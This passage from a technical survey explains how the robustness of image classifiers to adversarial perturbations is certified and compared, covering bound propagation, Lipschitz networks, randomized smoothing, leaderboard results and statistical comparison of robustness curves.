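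Interval bound propagation carries a range of possible values through the network. Each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The ReLUs replace negative values with 0, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.2. The score is then at least 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.15. Because this bound is negative, it does not prove that the predicted class stays the same. The bound is also lower than the true minimum, since h₁ reaches 0.2 only at (0.6, 0.6) and h₂ only at (0.6, 0.4), so no single image produces both.

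A linear relaxation keeps track of how the units depend on the inputs. If a ReLU's input a can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, its output never rises above the straight line joining the two ends of its graph:

ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l) / (u − l)

Here l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so each unit's output is at most a/2 + 0.1. Adding the two bounds cancels x₂ and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ − 0.3. Since x₁ is at most 0.6, the sum is at most 0.3 and the score is at least −0.05. This bound is better, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove robustness.

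Splitting finishes the job by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. If the first unit is off, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.05. The same holds if the first unit is on and the second is off. If both are on, h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ − 1, which is again at most 0.2. The score is positive in every case, so no change of up to 0.1 can cause an error. Repeating the calculation for other budgets gives the certified radii:

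| Method | Lowest possible score at ε = 0.1 | Certified ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.15 | 0.0625 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.05 | 0.083 |
| Linear relaxation with splitting | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The last radius is exact, because raising x₁ by 0.125 brings the score to zero.

This splitting procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the whole problem, divides it into cases if the bound is inconclusive, and keeps dividing only the cases that remain open. In the worst case it checks every on-off pattern of the units, so the method is complete for ReLU networks but can be very slow, though it needs fewer splits when the bounds settle cases early.

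The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Its α values are the slopes of the lines that bound units from below, which it needs for units that raise the score. Because ReLU(a) ≥ αa for any α between 0 and 1, every choice of slopes in that range gives a valid bound, and the program can adjust them by gradient ascent to improve it. The β values are weights that bring the conditions from the splits, such as "this unit is on", into the bound. In one comparison, *Veriphi* (2026) found that β-CROWN improved on the basic relaxation by up to 9%.

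α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition again in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,164 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. (Many of the problems concern aircraft control or other tasks, not images.) A close second, with 3,108, was Vibecheck, a "vibe-coded" verifier, meaning that its developers had an AI model write the code.

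In practice, soundness also depends on the software. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported verdict from α,β-CROWN, 94 from the fourth-placed tool and 955 from an early prototype. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while the network runs in finite precision. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a benchmark of rounding errors on which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong. Such errors matter most for images very close to a decision boundary.

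### Lipschitz bounds

A cheaper kind of certificate uses a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change. A network is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2 if moving the input by a distance t never moves the list of logits by more than L·t. Let M be the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up. To change the prediction, an attacker has to close this gap. If the logits move a total distance D, the most efficient way to close it is to lower the top logit by D/√2 and raise the runner-up by the same amount, which closes √2·D. A perturbation δ moves the logits by at most L‖δ‖₂, so it closes at most √2·L·‖δ‖₂. The prediction therefore cannot change within

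R = M / (√2·L)

Once L is known, one pass through the network gives both the prediction and its certificate. With L = 1, certifying the commonly used ℓ2 radius of 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.2.

A good value for L is hard to find. The standard method multiplies the constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is the most it can stretch any vector, and a ReLU's is 1. In the two-unit network above, each linear layer has a constant of √2, so L is at most 2. That network has a single score, so the formula doesn't need the factor of √2 for a pair of logits. The radius is therefore 0.25/2 = 0.125, which equals the true ℓ2 distance.

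In most networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, but the product of their constants is 100, so the certified radius is a hundred times too small. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and keep the product at 1. They also train the network to produce large margins, since otherwise the certified radii would be valid but close to zero.

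*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters. Its training procedure keeps the weight matrices orthogonal at every step. The network mixes information across the image by shifting some channels one position sideways, up or down, instead of using convolutions, and these shifts also preserve length. The attention layers of ordinary transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

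*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) argues that each block of its network has a constant of at most 2, and concludes that any stack of blocks does too. But for ten such blocks, the product rule only guarantees a constant of at most 1,024, so the paper's certificate for the whole network does not follow from the bound on each block.

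### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates need access to the network's weights. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions, but it certifies a smoothed classifier g built from the base classifier f, not f itself. g runs f on many noisy copies of the image, each made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the most frequent class.

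Suppose f returns the winning class on a fraction p of all possible noisy copies. Moving the image slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds largely overlap, so p can change only gradually. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski give the standard bound. After a move of ℓ2 length r, the fraction is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. (The worst case is a base classifier with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move.) The class keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which gives a certified radius of

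R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

The exact value of p is unknown, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit estimated from a sample. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives typical settings for CIFAR-10: σ = 0.25, 100 noisy copies to choose the class, 10,000 more to estimate p, and 99.9% confidence. If 9,000 of the 10,000 copies receive the chosen class, the lower limit on p is about 0.89. Since Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.23, or about 0.31. If the limit is below one half, the classifier abstains.

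If all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p is 0.9993 and the certified radius is about 0.80, the largest possible at these settings. A larger σ increases this maximum radius but makes the images harder to classify. In a comparison by Dhar and colleagues, plain smoothing on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 classified 75.3% of images correctly and certified none at a radius of 1. With σ = 0.5, it classified 65.2% correctly and certified 23.2% at that radius.

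The 99.9% confidence level means that the procedure may overestimate p, and so give too large a radius, on up to one image in a thousand on average. With 10,000 copies in full agreement, reducing the permitted error rate to one in a million lowers the radius only from about 0.80 to 0.75. Hu and colleagues consider the one-in-a-thousand risk unacceptable where security is critical, but their argument that reducing it would take many more samples seems overstated.

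A stronger objection is the amount of computation required, which is 10,100 passes through the network for each image with the settings above. Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 and propose a substitute that needs less computation, but its guarantee holds on average over images instead of for each one. Hu and colleagues note that the computation required has limited most evaluations of smoothing to at most 1,000 test images.

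A certificate for the smoothed classifier g does not cover the base classifier f. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.25 × √3,072, or about 14, while the certified radius in the example is 0.31. Practically none of the noisy copies fall within that radius, so the vote provides almost no direct evidence about how f behaves there. The base classifier could have an adversarial example at a distance of 0.05 without affecting the vote. The guarantee applies only to predictions made with g, which require repeated passes through f.

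An ℓ2 certificate also does not give an ℓ∞ certificate of the same size. If each of an image's d values changes by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of 0.31 on CIFAR-10 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.0056, or 1.4/255, well short of the usual 8/255. For an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees less than 1/255. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) mentions that researchers have still used this conversion to obtain leading ℓ∞ certificates, which suggests that large models are hard to certify in ℓ∞ directly.

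### Enclosing the true value

An early example from 2017 shows how attacks and certificates work together. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replaced each ReLU with its linear relaxation and calculated a bound on the worst-case loss with a single backward pass through a modified network. They then trained the network to minimise that bound. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing, they compared the result with standard training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1:

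| Data | Training | Error on unmodified images | Error under PGD | Certified upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | Certified | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Certified | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |

For the certified MNIST network, PGD found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the 10,000 test images, and the certificate proved that none exist for 94.18%. The network's true robust accuracy at this budget therefore lies between 94.18% and 95.89%. The remaining 171 images are undecided. A stronger attack could find adversarial examples for some of them and a tighter certificate could prove others safe, so either could narrow the interval.

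The interval is much wider for the standard network. PGD succeeded on 8,168 images, and the certificate covered none of the other 1,832. The network is not robust, but its robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to about 18%.

Researchers still use this combination of bounds. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares four training methods using a quick linear certificate, and uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the accuracy a complete verifier could prove.

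Computing a certificate doesn't require the true label, so certificates can also be used to check new images for possible attacks. Wong and Kolter suggest flagging every image whose prediction has no certificate at ε. This would catch every alteration within ε that turns a correct prediction into an error. It would also flag some harmless images, and on the standard MNIST network it would flag nearly every image.

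### Why a robust prediction can be hard to prove

Wong and Kolter also calculated the largest radius they could certify for each MNIST image. For correctly classified images, it was about 0.007 on the standard network and about 0.1 on the certified one. But the standard network had still classified 18% of the images correctly under PGD at 0.1, so for a typical image in this group, the attack distance was more than fourteen times the certified radius.

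The looseness comes from units whose input might be either positive or negative within the budget. If a ReLU is certainly on or certainly off, its linear relaxation is exact. If it is uncertain, the relaxation allows outputs that the unit cannot produce, and later layers can amplify the excess. In the two-unit example, the two uncertain units reduced the certified radius from 0.125 to 0.083. A standard network can have thousands of uncertain units, and its training does not discourage them.

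The difficulty of a proof depends on how a network computes its answers as well as on the answers themselves. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more uncertain units. The minimal perturbation for each image stays the same, but the proofs become harder for verifiers.

Even a complete verifier struggles to certify networks trained in the standard way. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, changing only the random seed, and gave α,β-CROWN five minutes for each of 100 images. It certified an average of 81.6% of the images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008. The steep fall is probably due more to the verifier running out of time than to adversarial examples, which should be rare on MNIST at such small budgets. At 0.007, the certified percentage had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage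 points across seeds, compared with only 0.057 points for ordinary accuracy.

Le and Cao surveyed eleven papers, all of which reported improvements in certified accuracy of less than 10 points. They conclude that such improvements may be no larger than chance variation between seeds. Their advice to report several training runs is sensible, but their networks were not trained for certification, and networks that are may vary much less.

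Certified training makes proofs easier by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound. This changes the weights to tighten the upper bound, for instance by making more units certainly on or certainly off. Since the bounds are very loose at first, trainers usually increase the perturbation budget, ε, gradually. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* describes one such schedule, in which ε rises from zero to 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 passes through the data.

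Training for certification usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images. The training penalises the network for bad outputs that the relaxation allows but no real image could cause, and a network with few uncertain units near each image is less flexible. In Wong and Kolter's experiments, the error on unmodified images rose by less than one point on MNIST but more than doubled on Fashion-MNIST. Accuracy falls further when the network is trained for a larger radius. Hu and colleagues trained the same two-billion-parameter design twice on ImageNet. The version trained for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 classified 57.0% of unmodified images correctly, and the version trained for a radius of 1 classified 41.0% correctly.

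Certified training does not always give higher verified accuracy than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one 8-bit step, *Veriphi* reports 94% verified accuracy for a network trained against PGD and almost none for one trained with interval bounds. On MNIST at 0.08, the network trained with interval bounds had the higher verified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result probably reflects a poor training run, since other networks trained partly with interval bounds have reached 66% verified accuracy at a budget nearly eight times as large.

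### Certified accuracies in 2026

The networks that reached 66% come from this year's verification competition. Their designers trained them with MTL-IBP, which combines the loss under an attack with the loss from interval bounds, and α,β-CROWN produced the proofs. The table compares them with LipNeXt and a smoothed network. The LipNeXt figures for CIFAR-10 come from one 512-million-parameter model trained partly on synthetic images.

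| Data | Classifier | Norm and budget | Accuracy on unmodified images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MTL-IBP, seven-layer network | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | MTL-IBP, wider network | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | MTL-IBP, seven-layer network | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
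| ImageNet | LipNeXt | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for the larger radius | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothed ResNet (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | ℓ2, 0.14 | not given | 56.08% |

At 2/255, the certificates alone cannot show whether the wider or the narrower MTL-IBP network is more robust. The wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of its images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower one. The wider network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the narrower network's from 66.04% to 72.62%.

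Certified and attack-based results can be compared fairly on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞. The best model on RobustBench classifies 75.28% of images correctly under AutoAttack, about 40 points more than the certified network. Loose proofs explain little of this difference. The verifier left only 1.34% of the certified network's images undecided, so its true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. Even the early adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, at 44.04% under AutoAttack, is probably more robust. It would be less robust only if AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for more than 7% of the images. Certified networks are therefore probably much less robust at this budget than the best networks tested only with attacks.

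The ImageNet results for the two kinds of certificate can be compared because 36/255 is about 0.14. Smoothing leads LipNeXt by about 15 points at that radius, but it takes 2,000 passes per image instead of one, and its guarantee is probabilistic. Neither figure is comparable with RobustBench's ImageNet results, which are for ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. Changing every value by that much gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6, far outside both certified radii.

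## How should the curves of two classifiers be compared?

If one classifier's robustness curve lies above another's at every budget, it is the more robust of the two in that norm. Often, though, the curves cross, and then the answer depends on the budget. Suppose classifiers A and B meet the same five images, with these minimal perturbations in ℓ∞, in units of 1/255 (the numbers are invented):

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
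|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |

Four ordinary ways of summarising the curves split evenly between the two:

| Summary | A | B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 80% | 40% | A |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 0% | 40% | B |
| Area under the curve (mean distance) | 5 | 6 | B |
| Median distance | 6 | 3 | A |

Robust accuracy at 4/255 is the right figure if the attacker can change each value by up to four steps. The median is the budget at which the attacker defeats half the images, and it doesn't reflect how much more change the other half could withstand. The area is the average change the attacker needs, and a single very robust image can dominate it. Image 5 accounts for half of B's total. If its distance were 9 instead of 15, B's area would drop to 4.8 and A's would be larger, but the other three rows would stay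 the same.

The curves normally cross when only one of the classifiers was adversarially trained. RobustBench lists a standard WideResNet-28-10 (a convolutional network with 28 layers, ten times wider than usual) that classifies 94.78% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly and none under attack at a budget of 8/255. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture classifies 92.44% correctly without an attack and 67.31% under attack at 8/255. The standard network is more accurate at a budget of zero and less accurate at 8/255, so the curves must cross in between.

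### Whole curves or one standard budget?

Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at only one budget, and five used a few. The other five examined the range of budgets in detail, but three of those were about randomized smoothing, which produces a radius for every image anyway.

They object to this practice because a ranking at one budget may fail at a slightly larger or smaller one. They proved that, for any two lists of budgets with none in common, one can construct a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget on one list and less robust at every budget on the other.

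Trained networks also change rank. Risse and colleagues measured these robust accuracies for four small CIFAR-10 networks (converted here from the errors they reported). "Margin training" penalises decision boundaries that pass close to training images.

| ℓ∞ budget | Adversarial training | Wong and Kolter's certified training | Margin and adversarial training | Margin training for several norms |
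|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training came first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are reasonable, since papers typically test CIFAR-10 models at 10/255 or less. The attack was plain PGD, so a stronger attack might reverse the one-point differences, but probably not the 19-point gap between adversarial and certified training at 8/255.

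A whole curve can also reveal when a network has been fitted too closely to the benchmark. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curves of networks trained for a budget of 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest that such training may move decision boundaries to just beyond the chosen budget, so that the network scores well at that budget but has little protection against larger perturbations.

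Two classifiers' curves can cross in one norm but not in another, even if both classifiers are linear. With weights (3, 4), every input's ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary is 1.4 times its ℓ∞ distance, while with weights (1, 0) the two distances are equal. Switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 therefore stretches the first classifier's curve by 40% along the distance axis and does not change the second's, which can create or remove a crossing.

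There are still good reasons to use a fixed budget. A researcher who chooses the budget after seeing the curves can make either A or B look better, and a shared standard prevents this. Croce and colleagues describe their leaderboard as a set of well-defined tasks, each with a stated norm and budget, and such results are easy to compare with those other people measured years earlier. Testing at one budget also takes less compute, since a curve with ten points takes about ten runs of AutoAttack. In some applications, there is a limit on what the attacker can change, and robustness beyond that limit is irrelevant.

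These arguments support having a standard budget, but not reporting accuracy only at that budget. Minimum-norm attacks now give the whole curve in one run, so saving compute is a weaker reason to report a single budget than it was in 2020. A sensible report would give both the accuracy at the standard budget and the curve.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues wanted a ranking of defences that needs no choice of ε. They start from the attack distances that their ensembles found for each model. For each image x, they take the largest distance that any model f in the pool M achieved:

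d*(x) = max over f in M of d(x; f)

The curve for these distances is the defence frontier. It belongs to an imaginary classifier that is as robust on each image as the best model in the pool. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model is the area under its own curve (AUREC) divided by the area under the frontier:

DOI(f) = AUREC(f) / AUREC*

Both areas extend to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. For the invented classifiers A and B, the frontier distances are 0, 5, 6, 10 and 15, with a mean of 7.2. A's index is 5/7.2 = 0.69 and B's is 6/7.2 = 0.83.

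Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten budgets to show why a single budget is not enough. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. The choice of summary can also change which of two models ranks higher. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ changes classified 70.3% of images correctly, compared with 58.9% for one trained against three norms together. The curves cross at a larger budget, and the second model scores slightly higher on the index, 60.4% to 59.5%.

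However, changes in rank can exaggerate changes in robustness. At that same ℓ2 budget, five of the 20 models were within 1.6 percentage points (16 of the 1,000 images) of one another, so a small change could move a model several places. On ImageNet, two of the models differed by one image at 4/255.

A model's index depends on the pool, but the index ranks models in the same order as their areas because every area is divided by the same number. Adding a third classifier with a distance of 40 on image 5 would raise the mean frontier distance to 12.2 and cut A's index to 0.41 and B's to 0.49, but B would still lead. An index of 0.83 from one pool therefore can't be compared with 0.83 from another. Scionis and colleagues have released their pool so that others can score new defences against the same frontier.

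Because the index is an area, it doesn't show where on the curve a model is robust, as its designers acknowledge. It also still depends on a choice of budgets, because it gives equal weight to every budget up to the end of the frontier, including any large enough to change what the picture shows. Researchers set the standard budgets to exclude such changes. If we count no distance beyond 8/255, B's mean falls from 6 to 4.2 and A's stays at 5, so A has the higher mean. An area with a stated upper limit seems a better summary than one whose limit depends on the most robust image in the pool.

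Scionis and colleagues also describe a way to save computation. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries per image already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, the new model cannot rank higher under the same evaluation, because further queries can only lower its curve. This does not prove that the new model is less robust, since a better attack might lower the established model's curve as well. Proving that one model is more robust than another requires a certificate for the first and an attack on the second. For example, the CIFAR-10 network with 35.49% certified accuracy at 8/255 is provably more robust at that budget than the standard network, which AutoAttack defeats on every image. Most pairs of adversarially trained networks cannot be compared this way because their certified accuracies are too low.

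### The current leaders

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has measured, which can be lower than AutoAttack's figure. The table gives the top two models for each data set, using RobustBench's separate list for CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software:

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Architecture | Extra training data | Unmodified images | Robust accuracy |
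|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same network with MeanSparse | As above | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | The same network with MeanSparse | As above | 75.13% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, a large vision transformer, with MIMIR pre-training | Not listed | 78.62% | 59.68% |
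| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | Not listed | 78.92% | 59.56% |

Running the same attack on two models is not always an equal test. MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training, seemed to raise the leading CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, the figure Bunzel reports for the most robust model. An attack that replaced the operation with a smoother one when computing gradients reduced this to 73.10%, below the accuracy of the network without MeanSparse. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100. A network with an earlier addition, based on differential equations, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples made for the original network reduced this to 64.20%.

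The CIFAR-10 standings have changed little in two years. All 98 robust models that Bunzel counted on the leaderboard in July 2026 date from 2024 or earlier. But the leaderboard does not include every result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, more than 11 points above the listed leader. The model, a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, was trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web.

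### Why a higher score may not mean a better method

Wang and colleagues used ordinary PGD-based adversarial training with a schedule that takes less compute, so their lead probably comes more from scale than from a better way of making networks robust. Model size and data also affect the other rankings. All ten leading CIFAR-10 entries use at least 20 million synthetic images, or build on a network trained with that many, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

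Some papers have several networks on RobustBench, and comparing them shows how much network size and extra training data matter. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) has four networks trained with a million synthetic images each. The smallest, with 18 layers, has a robust accuracy of 56.66%, and the largest, with 106 much wider layers, has 64.58%. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) has two networks of the same architecture, with a robust accuracy of 65.87% for the one trained with extra data and 57.14% for the one trained without it. Either factor alone can make a difference of eight or nine points, far more than the gap between most neighbours on the leaderboard.

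Training details also matter. Wang and colleagues kept the architecture and data fixed and found that a short final stage on full-size images raised accuracy under PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%. Published ImageNet models often differ in such details. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares four networks trained for the same budget, but one had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser, and the other three had stronger data augmentation (random changes that add variety to the training images).

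The same problem arises when measuring how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unmodified images. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best standard model, but only 7.6 points less accurate than standard models of the same or a similar architecture. More than a third of the 12.0-point gap therefore came from comparing different architectures. The 7.6-point figure is itself approximate, because more than half of the matches used a similar architecture instead of the same one.

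### Sampling error and paired comparison

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different curve. If a model has robust accuracy p on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the CIFAR-10 leader, tested on 10,000 images, this is 0.44 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±0.9 points. The interval is about ±1.4 points for ImageNet entries, which use 5,000 images. Scionis and colleagues used 1,000 images per model, which gives an interval of about ±3 points where robust accuracy is near 50%.

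These intervals are too wide for comparing two models, A and B, on the same n images, because images that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in robust accuracy. Let b be the number of images that only A classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only B does. The difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n.

Suppose classifier A withstands the attack on 540 of 1,000 images and classifier B on 520. If we treat the results as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that A is more robust. But if A alone withstands the attack on 40 images and B alone on 20, the paired standard error is only 0.8 points, and the lead is probably real. If those counts are instead 140 and 120, the paired standard error is 1.6 points, and the lead could easily be chance.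 Researchers need to publish results for each image because readers can't distinguish these cases from the two overall percentages.

The top two ImageNet models differ by 0.12 points, which is six images out of 5,000. If they disagreed on exactly six images, all in the leader's favour, that would be modest evidence of a real difference. If they disagreed on ten, split eight to two, the evidence would be weaker, because two equally robust models would split ten disagreements at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. Two separately trained networks almost certainly disagree on many more than ten images, so the top two are effectively tied.

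To compare whole curves, one can subtract B's distance from A's for each image. In the invented example, the differences are 0, 3, 3, −3 and −8. Their mean, −1, is the difference between the areas under the curves, and the individual values show that B's advantage comes from two images. With a real test set, resampling the images many times and recalculating both curves each time gives an interval for the gap at each budget.

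### Variation between training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce different networks, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the images. How much the networks differ depends on what is measured. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks were almost equally accurate on unmodified images, but their certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the best and worst seeds were as much as 83 points apart. If two training methods both varied this much, the difference between their averages over ten runs each would still have a standard error of about 13 points.

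Le and Cao split their 100 test images in half to check whether the seeds that gave high certified accuracy on one half also did so on the other. On MNIST, the certified accuracies on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966, so some of those networks were much easier to certify than others. On photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.311 at one perturbation budget. Le and Cao conclude that a seed that does well on one set of images may not do well on new data. Another possible explanation is that 50 images were too few. Each image changed the accuracy on its half by two percentage points, and the standard deviation across seeds at that budget was only about six points.

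Robust accuracy seems to vary much less, at least when training succeeds. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies fast adversarial training, which saves time by using very few attack steps. Its method scored 50.45% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over four runs. Without an added safeguard, half the runs ended in catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. An average over such runs would describe neither the successes nor the failures, so it is better to report the failure rate separately.

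The paper also reports a lead of 0.46 points over the strongest earlier fast method. That is more than twice the standard deviation between runs, but all the runs used the same test images, so this deviation excludes most of the sampling error, which is about 0.5 points for each model. The earlier method's score also came from an existing benchmark rather than from new runs alongside the others. The lead may be real, but a paired comparison is needed to tell.

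Several training runs are needed to decide which training method is better, but not to decide which of two finished networks to use, because the other networks that training might have produced don't affect that choice. However, anyone who trains ten networks and keeps the most robust should measure its robustness again on images that weren't used to choose it.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

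To attribute a difference between two curves to the training method, researchers need to keep the following the same:

- The test images, their preprocessing, and the treatment of images that a model misclassifies before any attack.
- The norm and the range of budgets, chosen before seeing the results. Even small departures creep in: RobustBench notes that seven of its CIFAR-10 entries use a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.
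- The attacks and the number of queries, with an equal effort to design an adaptive attack for each model. Extra effort against only one model can lower only that model's curve.
- The architecture, the training data (including synthetic images and pre-training), the augmentation and the length of training.
- The perturbation budget during training, if both methods use one.
- The amount of tuning, and the rule for choosing which saved version of the network to test. That choice should use separate validation images.
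- The number of training runs, with failed runs included in the results.

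## Does a distribution fitted to measured radii hold for new images and other training methods?

Measuring the distance to one image's nearest adversarial example exactly can take hours, so a full robustness curve takes a lot of computation. If these distances followed a known distribution, a researcher could measure a hundred images, fit the distribution, and estimate robust accuracy at any perturbation budget for untested images. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* and found that log-normal distributions described the distances well for small standard networks on MNIST. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, and the fit often failed on other networks.

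### Measuring the critical ε

The critical ε of a correctly classified image is the largest ℓ∞ budget at which no permitted change causes an error. In theory it equals the minimal perturbation, apart from a vanishingly small difference at the boundary. In practice, Bosman and colleagues tested a grid of budgets, which for MNIST ran from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. For each image, this gives the largest budget that a verifier proved safe and the smallest budget at which it found an adversarial example. The verification gap is the difference between these two budgets.

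Ordinary binary search has to wait for each result before it can halve the range, and a verifier can take seconds or hours, or never finish. Bosman and colleagues therefore ran two queries at once, at budgets that divided the remaining range into three equal parts. If the verifier finds an adversarial example within the smaller budget, that example also lies within the larger one, so the search cancels the query at the larger budget. If the verifier proves the larger budget safe, the smaller one is safe too.

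In tests on training images, running two queries at once cut the average time per image from 9,781 seconds to 6,717, but used about 25% more processor time. Running eight at once cut it to 4,433 seconds. Sixteen took longer than eight, probably because each query had less memory.

Each query had a limit of one processor hour. Suppose the verifier proves an image safe at 0.041, runs out of time at 0.043 and 0.045, and finds an adversarial example at 0.047. The recorded radius is 0.041, which is a lower bound on the true radius, and the gap between it and the smallest radius known to be unsafe is 0.006 instead of the usual 0.002. The recorded distribution therefore consists of lower bounds, and it is close to the true distribution only if most gaps are small.

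### Twelve standard networks on MNIST

The main experiment used 12 fully connected ReLU networks with standard training, which other verification researchers had already studied. Their test accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%. For each network, Bosman and colleagues took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and dropped those it misclassified. This left 1,147 training and 1,154 test cases. The measurements took about 8,100 processor hours, and failed queries widened the gap in only 61 of the 2,301 cases.

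The resulting curves cross, like those in the previous section. On training images, a network called net withstood every change up to 0.012 on all its images, while relu_4_1024 did so on 93%. For changes up to 0.04, the figures were 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024.

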